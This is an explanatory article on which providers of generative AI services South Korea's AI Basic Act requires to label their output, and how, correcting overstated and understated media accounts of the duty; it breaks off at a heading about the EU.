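# Does South Korea's AI Basic Act require labels on all generative AI output?

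## What is the AI Basic Act, and whom does it bind?

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 22 January 2026. It requires companies that provide AI services to label generative output of many kinds, from text to video, and not only deepfakes. The labelling duty does not apply to people who use those services, and the rules allow invisible labels and some exceptions. Many people know the Act through the overstated claim that everything made with generative AI in South Korea must now carry a label or watermark. In a typical version, the news site Semafor reported that "someone who fails to label AI content" there could face a fine of up to 30 million won, about US$20,000.

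CSET translates the Act's full title as the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. Some writers call it the AI Framework Act because "basic" and "framework" translate the same Korean word. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry through support for data centres, training data and skilled staff. A smaller part imposes duties on businesses, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (the ministry) enforces. Those duties apply mainly to generative AI and "high-impact" AI. Generative AI means systems that produce text, sound, images, video or other output by imitating the features of their input data. High-impact AI means AI in listed areas, such as hiring or medical devices, that may seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

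### From nineteen bills to one law

The Act took years to pass. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Sangchul Park, 2026) traces it to a government strategy of December 2019. Lawmakers in the National Assembly of 2020–2024 proposed eleven bills, and a subcommittee approved a combined version in February 2023. Citizen groups and the National Human Rights Commission opposed that version, and it lapsed when the Assembly's term ended.

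In the next Assembly, lawmakers started again with nineteen bills, which the science committee merged into one on 26 November 2024. In December, the chairman of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee argued for passing the merged bill first and fixing any unfinished parts later by amendment. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* notes that it won overwhelming support from both sides during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. The Act was promulgated on 21 January 2025, and businesses then had a year to prepare. A bill to delay enforcement by three more years failed in committee.

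The government promulgated the first substantial amendments to the AI Basic Act on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. According to Asia Business Daily, a reorganisation of the national AI strategy committee and support for specialist staff applied from 22 January, while measures that needed further rules, such as those promoting AI in the public sector, applied from 21 July. These amendments did not change who must label what. A bill introduced in July 2026 would change this by requiring developers to apply machine-readable labels and service providers to apply labels that people can clearly recognise. The bill was still before the Assembly in mid-November, according to the lawyer Lee Keun-woo (2026) in his column *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* ("Does our company use AI or provide it?").

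### Statute, decree and guidelines

Anyone who reads about the labelling duty will meet rules from three different levels, and they do not carry the same legal weight.

The Act is a statute. Its Article 31 creates transparency duties to tell users beforehand that a service runs on AI, label the output, and label deepfakes more conspicuously. The article's fourth paragraph leaves the methods and exceptions to a presidential decree. This Enforcement Decree is also binding and took effect on the same day as the Act. Article 23 of the decree covers notices and labels.

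The guidelines that the ministry published in January 2026, including the Transparency Guidelines, rank below the decree. They contain most of the practical detail and nearly all the worked examples, but Park points out that they do not bind courts. Some English accounts do not clearly separate the guidelines from the decree. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* discusses the two together and calls them "interpretive rather than legally binding", which is true only of the guidelines. Because the ministry wrote the guidelines, a company that follows them can reasonably expect the ministry to take no action against it. If a dispute went to court, though, the judges could read the statute differently, and there is a serious argument that they should do so on the question of who counts as a regulated business.

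### Operator, user, affected person

Article 2 of the Act defines the parties. An *AI business operator* is a corporation, organisation, individual or state institution that does business related to the AI industry as an *AI developer*, an *AI-using business operator* or both. An AI developer develops and provides AI. An AI-using business operator provides AI products or services using AI that a developer has provided. A *user* is a person who receives AI products or services. An *affected person* is someone whose life, physical safety and basic rights an AI product or service significantly affects.

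The duties apply only to operators. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim describes users as outside the Act's regulatory scope in its *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

An "AI-using business operator", as Lee Keun-woo explains, is a business that builds its own service out of someone else's AI and offers that service to others. The name causes a good deal of the confusion because it sounds like any business that uses AI. Whether a business fits the term depends on whom the AI reaches.

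Shin & Kim gives Naver, with its HyperCLOVA model, and OpenAI, with ChatGPT, as examples of AI developers. A developer that runs its own chatbot for the public must give the notices and apply the labels itself. Its duties are less clear when it only supplies a model to other businesses. The business news outlet Bizhankook describes a company B that builds a service on company A's model through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. It places the transparency duties on B because B delivers the service to the user. But Shin & Kim, discussing software that makes actors look younger, says both the technology's developer and the firm that sells it to film-makers must comply. Article 31(2) would cover both as worded, because it applies to any operator that "provides generative AI or a product or service using it". The ministry takes a narrower approach and looks to the last provider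 in the chain.

An online shop might connect another firm's language model to its website to answer customers' questions. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* ("Our company needs an 'AI map'"), treats such a shop as the standard example of an AI-using business operator. Even if the shop trained no part of the model, its customers deal directly with an AI service that it provides, so it owes them the notice and the label.

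A YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora and posts them is a user and has no obligations under the Act, according to Shin & Kim. The operator is the company that provides Sora. The Act also provides no way to penalise a non-operator who removes a label when sharing the video.

The Transparency Guidelines treat a film studio that uses AI effects as a user too, even though it is a business and sells the result, because it gives its audience a film rather than an AI service. Lee Keun-woo compares the studio to a bakery, which does not become an oven dealer by selling bread baked in an oven it bought. If the studio opened a chatbot that let fans talk to a character, it would be an operator for the chatbot.

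A company does not become an operator just because its staff use generative AI for internal paperwork, such as summarising documents, according to Lee Kwang-wook. The Enforcement Decree also exempts operators from the notice and label requirements for AI they use only for their own internal work.

The exemption for the film studio, and for any other business that uses AI in its own work, is the most open to challenge. It rests on the ministry's guidelines, which exclude those who only sell what AI has helped them make. Park argues that the definition's wording and its origins in the EU's AI Act both support the opposite reading. He thinks an operator that provides something "by use of" AI is most naturally a business that uses AI, which EU law calls a deployer. Park is not neutral, since he led a group that drafted amendments to the Act, but his point about the wording is fair. If a court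 accepted it, many more Korean businesses would count as operators. The YouTuber who makes videos as a hobby would probably still be exempt, because the Act covers only those doing business related to the AI industry.

Park's example of hiring software shows the effect of the ministry's reading. Company A develops a hiring tool, B resells it, C uses it to choose staff, and D applies for a job. A and B are operators, C is the user, and D, whom the software evaluates, is only an affected person. A and B must therefore tell C that the tool uses AI, although C presumably knows this already, but Article 31 does not require anyone to tell D. The only provision concerned with affected persons is an article under which operators of high-impact AI should try to assess its effect on people's basic rights. C can still be subject to other laws, as Lee Keun-woo notes.

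### One company, several roles

The definitions depend on what a company provides, so a company's role can differ from one service to another. Lee Keun-woo imagines a firm that is a user when its staff run a translation tool, an AI-using business operator when it offers customers a support chatbot, and a developer when it provides a screening model it trained itself. He advises companies to determine their role for each service and to reassess it whenever they change a feature or widen its purpose.

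Under the ministry's guidelines on high-impact AI, a company that tunes a purchased model for better performance remains an AI-using business operator, but one that significantly changes the model's functions becomes a developer. The criteria are whether the original developer could have foreseen the change, whether the purpose is new, and how much the system's structure and functions have changed. Lee thinks that, under these criteria, a company that adds prompts and a search of its documents to a general model probably keeps its role, while one that retrains the model on its own data to assess loan applications probably becomes a developer. A company that hires someone else to build a system can also count as the developer if it effectively controls the design.

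### Foreign providers

Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users in South Korea. A provider in California whose image generator has users in South Korea therefore owes them the same notices and labels as a provider in Seoul. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* suggests the Act may reach further than the EU's AI Act, since an indirect effect on the Korean market might be enough. The Act does not cover AI used solely for national defence or security.

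Some foreign operators must also appoint a representative in South Korea. This applies to those with no address or office in the country that had, in the previous year, total revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI-service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months. It also applies to an operator that the ministry has fined for defying an order. Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation* reports that, according to officials, only Google and OpenAI met the criteria when the Act took effect. Foreign providers that don't meet the criteria need no representative, but they must still fulfil the Act's other duties.

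### Fines, orders and the grace period

The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won. Article 43 permits it for failing to give users prior notice, failing to appoint a required representative, or failing to obey a ministry order. The Future of Privacy Forum and the law firm BKL both list these three grounds, which do not include a missing output label.

The ministry must deal with a missing label in stages. Under Article 40, it can investigate a suspected breach, inspect the company's premises and demand records. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it. The company can be fined only if it ignores the order. Shin & Kim likewise distinguishes between a labelling breach, which leads to a corrective order, and a missing prior notice, which leads to a fine, and makes no exception for deepfakes.

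Suppose a company offers an image generator without telling users that it runs on AI or labelling the images. The ministry could fine the company immediately for the missing notice, unless the use of AI was obvious. But it would have to issue an order before fining the company for the unlabelled images. So Semafor's "someone" would have to be an operator that had already disobeyed such an order.

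The Act's duties have applied since 22 January 2026, but the ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it will generally not investigate, issue corrective orders or impose fines. Routine enforcement can therefore begin no earlier than 22 January 2027. The ministry has made an exception for cases of serious harm. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* mentions loss of life and human-rights violations, and Asia Business Daily adds damage to the nation.

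## Which outputs must be labelled, and how?

Article 31 of the Act places three duties on operators, and a single service can owe all of them at once.

| | Prior notice | Output label | Deepfake notice or label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provision | Article 31(1) | Article 31(2) | Article 31(3) |
| Who owes it | An operator whose product or service uses generative or high-impact AI | An operator that provides generative AI, or a product or service using it | An operator that uses AI to provide sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality |
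| What users must learn | The product or service runs on such AI | Generative AI produced this output | An AI system produced this output |
| Form | A statement before use, in the terms, the contract, the manual, on the screen or on the premises | A label that people can perceive, or a machine-readable label plus at least one text or voice notice | A notice or label that users can clearly recognise, suited to their age and circumstances |

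The popular claim that the Act requires labels on all generative AI output comes from Article 31(2). As written, its labelling duty does not depend on how realistic or risky the output is. It covers a cartoon cat, a paragraph of advertising copy or a block of computer code if a company's generative AI service made it for a user.

The deepfake rule is much narrower. It covers sound, images, video and similar output that people would struggle to tell from the real thing, so it does not seem to cover a chatbot's text, however misleading. A realistic AI-made video falls under both rules, and in practice the deepfake rule determines what its label must look like.

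The prior notice requirement, unlike the labelling requirement, also covers high-impact AI that is not generative. For example, a provider that sells loan-scoring software to a bank must tell the bank that the product runs on high-impact AI. It does not have to label the scores, because Article 31(2) covers only generative AI. If the provider added a feature that drafted refusal letters, it would have to label the letters.

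### What Article 23 of the decree adds

Prior notice is the easiest of the duties to meet. Under Article 23(1) of the Enforcement Decree, an operator can put the notice in its terms of use or contract, show it on the screen, or post it where it provides the service. For an app, a sentence in the terms of use is enough. Shin & Kim add that a business serving people in person should post the notice where they will see it before they use the service.

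Article 23(2) lets the operator use an output label that people can perceive, such as a logo on a picture or a spoken announcement. The operator can instead use a machine-readable label, such as metadata (information stored in the file alongside the content) or a digital watermark (a hidden pattern that software can detect). An operator that does this must also tell the user at least once, in text or by voice, that AI made the output. The ministry added this condition after the chair of the National Assembly's science committee told it to.

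The extra notice goes to the person using the service and does not have to appear in the output. Someone who later sees the picture on social media may therefore see no sign that AI made it, even though the company has complied with the decree.

Article 23(3) sets two requirements for deepfake output. Users must be able to check the notice or label easily, by sight, by hearing or with software. The operator must also consider the age and the physical and social circumstances of its main users, so small print would probably not be enough on a service for young children.

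The reference to software is a little puzzling, since software is what reads metadata. But the Act requires a form that users can clearly recognise, and the Transparency Guidelines exclude machine-readable labels for deepfakes that leave the service. Excluding them seems the better reading, because a person watching a fake news clip is unlikely to run it through a detector.

### When an operator need not notify or label

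The decree has two main exceptions. The first applies when the use of AI is already apparent. According to Shin & Kim, it can be apparent from the name of the product or service, from text on the screen or the product's exterior, or from the output itself. The second applies when an operator uses the AI only for its own internal business.

CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, described an earlier draft that let the minister define further exemptions. Shin & Kim list only the two exceptions for the decree in force.

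Each exception can apply to more than one of the three duties. According to Shin & Kim's summary, each can lift "all or part" of the notice and labelling duties, so how much it lifts depends on the facts.

Internal use is the simpler case. It should lift all three duties, because there is no outside user to inform.

The exception for apparent AI use most clearly removes the duty to give prior notice. A product name like "AI Image Maker" already tells users that the product uses AI. It is less clear whether the exception also removes the duty to label output, because a downloaded picture may be seen without the product's name. Under the guidelines, a disclosure in the interface does not replace the label on a file that leaves the service, so an obvious product name probably removes the need for a label only while the picture stays within the service. The exception could also cover files that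 leave the service if the output itself makes its AI origin clear.

It will rarely help with deepfakes, because output that people cannot tell from reality does not show that AI made it. The service's name or screen might still make this clear to the user, but the guidelines require a label that people can recognise after the file leaves the service.

### Inside the service

The ministry published its labelling guidelines on 21 January 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* records a revised version on 27 January. Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reports that the ministry wrote the guidelines because companies had complained that they could not apply the Act and the decree on their own. The guidelines distinguish output that a user sees within the service from output that the user takes elsewhere.

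Within the service, the operator can either mark the output or tell users through the interface. It does not have to embed a watermark in every picture or sound. Shin &amp; Kim set out what the guidelines accept for different kinds of service:

- A chatbot can open with a notice or keep a logo in the chat window. If there is no room for a sentence, the explanation can appear when the user hovers over a symbol.
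- A voice assistant can announce itself by voice or on a screen before use, and a talking appliance can carry the notice on its casing. If the user starts each exchange by calling the assistant, it need not repeat the notice with every answer.
- A game can mark an AI-driven character in the character's name or in its first line of dialogue. For AI-made voices, it can notify players when they log in.
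- A tool that helps people write documents can show a logo and give a notice before use, without labelling each piece of text.

In Shin & Kim's view, an entertainment company that creates a virtual singer who chats with fans would be running a conversational service and could follow the chatbot rules.

With these methods, prior notice and the output label differ little in practice. A chatbot's opening message, shown before the user types anything, seems to satisfy both. Lee Kwang-wook therefore advises companies to work out where, to whom and how each service should disclose its use of AI, rather than paste the same sentence onto every screen.

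### From creation to download

Suppose a user asks a company's generative AI app for a short story, a cartoon of a fox and a realistic video of a flooded underground station. The company gave prior notice on the sign-up screen. While the user views the results in the app, a clear notice in the interface can cover all three, but the notice for the video must meet the stricter standard of clear recognition.

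Once a user downloads or shares an output, the output itself must carry the label, even if the app has already shown one on screen.

If the app provides the story as a file, the company can label it in the document's header or in the file's metadata. If it chooses metadata, it must also display or speak a notice when the user downloads the file. For computer code, the label can go in the project description or in a code comment. None of these methods suits a paragraph that the user copies from the chat window into an email.

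An AI-generated cartoon needs a label, but not necessarily one that its audience can see. The company can either place a visible logo in the picture or hide a watermark or metadata in the file and tell the user at download that AI made it. The news site Digital Today reports that the ministry's briefing on the day before the Act took effect used animated webtoons (Korean online comics) as an example of output that may carry an invisible watermark because it is not a deepfake.

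Viewers could mistake the flood clip for real footage, so the company must give it a label that people can perceive throughout, such as a logo in the corner. It cannot rely on a watermark or metadata. An ordinary AI-made video, such as an animation of the fox, would need only a notice at the start, a logo on part of the screen or an invisible label.

According to the Korean text of Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) ("The AI Basic Act and the content industry"), "throughout" means for the whole of the section that AI generated, a narrower meaning than some English summaries suggest. If a ten-minute video contains twenty seconds of AI-generated flood footage, the logo has to stay on for those twenty seconds.

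The rules for audio are less strict. A brief spoken statement at the start of a recording is enough, and the operator need not repeat it. The guidelines do not accept invisible labels for deepfake audio or video, but they do not appear to require a continuous signal for audio. A convincing imitation of someone's voice could therefore have its only audible label in the first few seconds, where it would be easy to cut. The rules probably differ because constant announcements would make most recordings unusable, but people are left with weaker protection against deepfake audio than against deepfake video.

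Other formats follow the same pattern. For a slide deck, the operator can put a label on part of the first slide or a machine-readable one in the file's author field.

### Artistic works

When deepfake output is, or forms part of, an artistic or creative work, Article 31(3) still requires the operator to disclose it, but allows the operator to do so in a way that does not hinder the work's exhibition or enjoyment. According to Shin &amp; Kim, the operator can show the notice at a different time from the main content or use a method that viewers cannot see.

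An ordinary deepfake clip needs a clear, human-recognisable label, but Shin & Kim says an artistic work may carry an invisible one. Asia Business Daily reports that deepfakes need the clear label "without exception", which is too broad if Shin & Kim is right.

The allowance is also of limited use to artists, because a film studio that only uses AI effects is a user and owes no label anyway. It matters to the company that supplies the video generator, which may not know what a customer plans to do with a clip. The same twenty-second clip of a flood could end up in a feature film or in a false news report. A supplier that works only with film-makers can apply the allowance with some confidence, but the supplier of a general-purpose app has less basis for doing so, and the cautious choice is to leave the logo on.

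### A screenshot from a game

The distinction between output inside and outside a service is hard to apply to games, because a single frame can combine hand-drawn scenery, AI-made characters and text that a model has just generated. This raises the question of whether the image needs a label when a player saves or shares that frame.

The problem arises only if the studio built AI characters or live text generation into the game. A studio that used AI only to produce concept art or quest text may, like the film studio, be a mere user. Moon Young-soo (2026), in *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?* ("Do screenshots of games made with AI need a watermark too?"), reports that Jeong Ho-seon, a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, discussed the screenshot question at a seminar for game companies in August 2026.

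Read literally, the guidelines seem to require a label. The frame contains AI output, the game lets users export it, and output that leaves a service must carry its own label.

Jeong disagrees, arguing that perfect real-time watermarking of a game that blends countless elements is close to technically impossible. He also considers screenshots and recordings incidental features that let players keep a record of their play, so he thinks labelling the entire file would be excessive given the Act's purpose. He thinks a studio can protect itself by stating on the loading screen or in the terms that AI helped make some backgrounds and characters, and by keeping internal logs of its AI use.

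His argument about purpose is stronger than his technical one. A screenshot that is plainly from a game will deceive few people, and a label on the whole image could wrongly suggest that AI also made the hand-drawn parts. But this argument would not easily cover a recorded clip with a realistic AI-made voice, which someone could take out of the game and pass off as real. As for the technical argument, tracking every AI-made element in every frame would be very difficult, but the decree also accepts metadata, and a game could add a line of it to each saved file and show a short message when the player saves.

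Jeong's view is one lawyer's opinion, offered to an industry his firm advises, and it does not bind the ministry or a court. A studio that wants to be safe could label the files anyway. The question is different when players use their phone's or computer's own screenshot function, because the studio does not provide it.

### Are invisible labels practical?

Companies have asked about labelling more than any other topic since the Act took effect. The ministry's help desk handled 552 consultations in about its first ten weeks, and 51% of the questions concerned labelling, according to Digital Today. By late September, 212 of 461 online queries (46%) were about transparency, according to Cho Byeo-ri (2026) in the Electronic Times article *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* ("Gaps in interpretation across the AI Basic Act").

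According to Cho, critics say invisible labels are impractical because a company that uses one to avoid putting an intrusive logo on its images must still give a text or voice notice.

The complaint has some merit, though "impractical" is too strong for many services. An app with a download button can show one line of text beside the button, with no visible label on the picture itself. Notice is harder to give when a service delivers files automatically and has no screen to show a message.

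The stronger objection is that the notice goes to the person who asked an image generator for the picture, who already knows that AI made it. The people who might be misled are those who see the picture later, and they get only the hidden label, which they would need software to read. The company can at least word the notice to tell the user that the file is marked as AI-made, but the decree requires the notice only to disclose the AI origin.

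Businesses also differ in their technical ability to label output. A legal expert whom Cho quotes says it would be more efficient to make model developers responsible, because they can build in an invisible watermark, while a business that connects to someone else's model often cannot. CCIA took nearly the opposite position in its 2025 comments on the draft decree, asking the ministry to place the transparency duties on the businesses that deploy AI and not on developers. Developers are better placed to mark a file when the model creates it, and the businesses that deal with users are better placed to show them a message. The bill of July 2026 would divide the duties in this way.

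Startups have raised a more basic doubt about what counts as AI output. In *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* ("The AI Basic Act's labelling duty: what worries the industry?"), a paper for the industry group Startup Alliance that gives the author's own views, Jeong Ju-yeon (2026) points out that companies often use AI to edit, convert or help produce material rather than create it from nothing. A uniform label on all such work could burden businesses while doing little to protect users. The exemption for individual pieces of text in a document tool eases this problem only inside the service. If a user writes a ten-page report, has AI polish one paragraph and then downloads the file, a label in the header could suggest that AI wrote all ten pages.

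Jeong also asks whether labels will remain intact when people share files. Metadata is especially easy to lose because many websites strip it from images when users upload them. A company that relies on metadata can therefore meet its duty when a user downloads an image, but the label can be lost the first time someone posts it.

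## How was the labelling duty overstated?

The earliest summaries of the Act were mostly accurate. On 30 December 2024, four days after the Assembly's vote, Shin & Kim listed the three duties in Article 31 and placed all of them on businesses. Shorter accounts left out who had these duties. Writing for the privacy association IAPP in January 2025, Andrews said in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map* that the bill "requires generative AI content to be labeled" and left enforcement to later rules. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* similarly describes the Act as "requiring the use of labels on generative AI". Neither phrase is false, but both omit who must do the labelling, so readers could easily assume that everyone must.

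### A separate plan for advertisements

A government plan of December 2025 made that guess more plausible. In *South Korea to require advertisers to label AI-generated ads*, Kim Tong-hyung (2025) reported for the Associated Press that "anyone who creates, edits, and posts AI-generated photos or videos" would have to label them. He was quoting Lee Dong-hoon, an official at the Office for Government Policy Coordination, who was describing a campaign against online advertisements in which invented experts and deepfaked celebrities sell food and medicine. Under the plan, platform users could not remove the labels, and platforms would have to make sure advertisers complied.

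The government planned to do this by revising the telecommunications act and related laws, not through the AI Basic Act. But it hoped to start in early 2026, just as the AI Basic Act took effect, and at least one outlet linked the two. The website Parameter reported that the rule for anyone who produces, edits or uploads AI images "draws directly from Korea's broader AI Framework Act".

### The headlines of January and February 2026

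When the ministry announced on 21 January that the Act would take effect the next day, Digital Today ran the headline "South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content". But the article itself explained that only AI businesses have to label, not users, and that companies can choose among several methods. Much of the foreign coverage also paired a broad headline with a narrower text.

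The photography press is a good example because its readers mostly use AI tools rather than provide them. PetaPixel's headline of 29 January, *South Korea's Landmark Laws Require Labels on AI-Generated Content*, could easily have led a photographer to think that every AI picture posted in South Korea needed a label. The article correctly placed the duty on "companies providing AI services" and mentioned the grace period, but it said the Act took effect "today", a week after it actually did. Gavilan's *South Korea's New AI Law Requires Labels for AI-Generated Content*, on the site DIY Photography, also named developers and companies, but suggested that the law set expectations for photographers and "anyone who uses AI tools as part of their workflow". The law affects them only indirectly, when a tool's provider marks the files they make with it.

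In *South Korea Passes 'World's First' Law to Label AI-Generated Content*, published in eWeek on 2 February, Shein (2026) wrote that the duty fell on companies and that text, images, sound and video made with generative AI "must include invisible digital watermarks". Such watermarks are only one of the permitted methods. She also wrote that the Act applies to Korean companies of all sizes, which leaves out the foreign providers it covers. Beebom's *South Korea Orders AI Firms to Label AI Content or Pay Fines* has a more accurate headline than most because it specifies AI firms. The words "or pay fines" suggest immediate penalties, but the article mentions a one-year grace period.

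The clearest overstatement appeared in *S. Korea Enacts World-First AI Law Amid Industry Concerns* (Choo, 2026), published on 28 January by the news site Startup Recipe. Choo wrote that AI service providers must "display visible watermarks on all AI-generated audio, images, and video". This is wrong about visibility and omits text, which the Act also covers. Yet Choo correctly noted that a film-maker who uses AI for minor background edits has nothing to disclose.

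Wonhee Cho's article for Anime News Network, *South Korea's New AI Law Raises Questions for Webtoon Creators, Platforms*, was one of the better accounts. It explained that the law does not regulate individuals who simply use AI tools and that webtoons may carry invisible marks, although its headline implied that the law might bind creators. It wrongly included companies that "distribute AI-generated works" among those that must label. A webtoon platform is an operator if it offers an AI drawing tool, but probably not if it only publishes finished comics, since Shin & Kim places a streaming service that shows a film with AI effects outside the duty.

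Three of these articles (PetaPixel, Gavilan and Shein) cite the same report in The Guardian. PetaPixel cites it as saying that cartoons and other plainly artificial images must carry invisible watermarks, and Shein uses nearly the same wording. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they describe the rule correctly.

Korean coverage also overstated the duty, as late as October. Bang Eun-ju (2026) opened a ZDNet Korea article, *마크애니, AI 기본법 대응 돕는다* ("MarkAny helps firms comply with the AI Basic Act"), by stating that watermarks on generative AI output had become mandatory. The article promotes MarkAny, which sells watermarking technology and holds more than 150 related patents. MarkAny was giving small firms a free package that combines visible and invisible watermarks with C2PA, an international standard for recording where a file came from.

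The package may well be useful. The company gives it away but still has a commercial interest, because firms that adopt it may later buy other products. The Act requires a label, but the label need not be a watermark. A firm that thinks the law requires a watermark could conclude that it needs specialist software when a sentence in a document header would be enough.

### Four claims in one sentence

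In the popular account of the law, the duty covers every output, everyone who publishes AI content must label it, the label must be visible, and the government is already fining people who don't comply.

The claim that every output needs a label is nearly true. Article 31(2) covers whatever an operator's generative AI service makes for its users, even if the output is harmless or obviously artificial. There are exceptions where an operator uses AI internally or the use of AI is already obvious. Asia Business Daily reports that the ministry also doesn't count someone who builds an image generator purely as a hobby or for a single occasion as an operator, so nobody has to label its pictures. If the same person keeps the tool running and updated for promotional or commercial purposes, the duty applies.

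The Act does not require everyone who publishes AI content to label it. The ministry said this at a press briefing on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect and before any of the foreign headlines above appeared. Shim Si-seop, an official in its AI safety and trust division, said that only those who provide AI products or services count as operators, and that people who obtain photos or videos from generative AI are not subject to the law. According to Asia Business Daily, the duty therefore does not apply to media outlets that broadcast such material or creators who post it on social media or YouTube. A webtoon artist who removes the watermark from a generated image is not at fault either, as long as the provider applied it.

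Even if a court rejected the ministry's reading, the duty would not reach everyone who posts a picture.

Some publishers do have to label AI content under advertising law, which is separate from the AI Basic Act. Since 1 June 2026, the Korea Fair Trade Commission's advertising guidelines have required advertisers to disclose that an endorser is an AI-generated character. Inside Retail's *Korea tightens rules on AI advertising to prevent consumer confusion* (2026) explains that a sponsored blog post must carry a phrase such as "contains a virtual character" in its title or opening. In a photo or video, the label must stay near the character for as long as it is on screen. A cosmetics brand that posts a video of an AI-generated dermatologist endorsing its product must therefore label her, even if the brand is only a user under the AI Basic Act. This rule covers endorsements, so it does not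 show that all generative AI output must be labelled.

Labels must be visible on deepfake images and video, except in artistic works. For most other output, the operator can choose visible or invisible labels. Choo and Shein both misreported this rule, one saying that labels must be visible and the other that they must be invisible.

The ministry will generally not impose fines until at least 22 January 2027. PetaPixel and Beebom both reported this grace period but presented the maximum fine of 30 million won as the penalty for failing to label. An operator that omits a label would first receive an order to correct it. Of the four claims, only the claim about fines could become partly true without a change to the Act, once the grace period ends.

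### The opposite error: only deepfakes

Some accounts make the duty seem narrower than it is. LexisNexis' *South Korean law to regulate AI takes effect*, a news report of 22 January 2026, mentions advance notice for generative AI services and clear labels for content that people cannot readily tell from reality. It refers to "other requirements" without naming the general label. A reader could reasonably conclude that companies need not label AI-generated cartoons or essays.

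Only the deepfake paragraph of Article 31 depends on realism, so the general duty to label generative AI output also covers output that is not realistic. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) correctly separates the two duties. It describes the clear notice required for realistic sound, images and video, then adds that operators of generative AI "must also include a label" on what their systems produce. Foley & Lardner's *South Korea National Assembly passes new AI bill* likewise treats marking photorealistic output as an additional obligation.

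The error probably persists because it is close to the truth. Deepfakes are the only output for which the rules require a label that people can perceive. Shortening this to "only deepfakes need labels" leaves out the machine-readable label and the accompanying notice. The mistake is hard to notice because much of what people see online looks the same either way, since a cartoon with hidden metadata has no visible mark.

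### Pending bills as evidence of the present law

Lawmakers proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* ("From managing high-risk AI to easing labels on output"). By 7 August, seven had gone to the science committee and two were in public notice. Two of the nine concern labels on AI output. Digital Today and Digital Policy Alert describe three more proposals, two of which would amend the Network Act, South Korea's main law on online services.

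| Bill | What it would change | Last recorded status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim Woo-young, 8 July 2026, AI Basic Act | No label where AI only assists with standard editing, or does not substantially change the user's material or its meaning | Pending on 7 August 2026 |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, late July 2026, AI Basic Act | Machine-readable labels from developers, and labels people can recognise from service providers | Under committee review on 28 September 2026; still before the Assembly in mid-November, according to Lee Keun-woo |
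| Kim Dae-sik, by May 2026, AI Basic Act | A mark inside the output that users can clearly identify, and criminal penalties for damaging, forging or altering it | Introduced by May 2026 |
| Cho In-cheol, early 2026, Network Act | A ban on tampering with marks during distribution, and technical duties for large platforms | Introduced by May 2026 |
| Bill No. 2219336, 18 June 2026, Network Act | Rules on preserving AI labels | Under deliberation in June 2026 |

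A bill is only indirect evidence of what the law now means, since a lawmaker may propose an exemption just to settle a doubt. Still, Kim Woo-young's bill would have little purpose if the present duty were narrow. Park Soo-hyung (2026), in *생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화* ("Partial easing of the generative AI labelling duty"), reports the concern behind the bill, that the duty may extend to background generation, colour correction and tidying up a picture. Kim says he wants to stop companies from hiding their use of AI without discouraging people from using it as an ordinary tool.

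He presents the bill partly as relief for creators, which can suggest that creators themselves have a duty to label. If a photographer corrects the colours of a holiday picture with an AI app, the app's provider may have to label the result. The photographer then has a file marked as AI-made, even though almost everything in it came from a camera. The bill would also replace the Act's loose reference to artistic and creative works with "cultural products" as defined in another statute, and would allow the least intrusive notice necessary for them.

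Ahn Cheol-soo's bill points to another way in which the labelling duty is broad. The Act places the duty on operators as a group and lets each choose its form of label, without assigning hidden marks to developers and visible ones to the businesses that deal with users. The committee review that Cho Byeo-ri reported in September has not yet changed this.

Kim Dae-sik's proposal would add to the Act a mark that users can clearly identify. There would be less reason to add one if the Act already required every label to be visible, so the proposal is evidence against the claim that it does.

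### After the file leaves the provider

The proposals on tampering and distribution show most clearly how limited the duty is. An AI company can label a realistic video as the rules require, and a user can then crop out the label and upload the clip to a social network. The AI Basic Act does not punish the user for this, and it does not clearly require the network to preserve or restore the label.

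Digital Today reports that instructions for removing watermarks are spreading on social media and YouTube, some of which need only the tools built into Windows or macOS. Cho In-cheol's bill would allow fines of up to 10 million won for breaking its rules on tampering and platform safeguards. Kim Dae-sik's bill would make tampering a crime with a fine of up to 20 million won. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, told Digital Today that the law should introduce the concept of a distributor to cover platforms such as YouTube.

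At a seminar on 16 November 2026, Park Ji-yeon, a lawyer at BKL, said that the law still does not clearly oblige social networks and streaming platforms to keep labels in place. Hong Ji-hu (2026), in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* ("Labels on AI output: a gap in platforms' responsibility"), reports her argument that the company that must apply a label is often not the one that can preserve it, so the law should state who is responsible for each task. She would put the platforms' duty in a separate statute, which seems sensible because the AI Basic Act regulates businesses that provide AI, and a platform can spread AI content without providing any AI itself.

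Digital Today also cites police figures of 1,827 deepfake sex crimes between November 2024 and October 2025 as a reason for stronger rules. Better labels would do little about these crimes, because the people who make such videos have good reason to remove the labels, and a sexual deepfake of a real person harms its victim even when viewers know it is fake.

### How the EU differs

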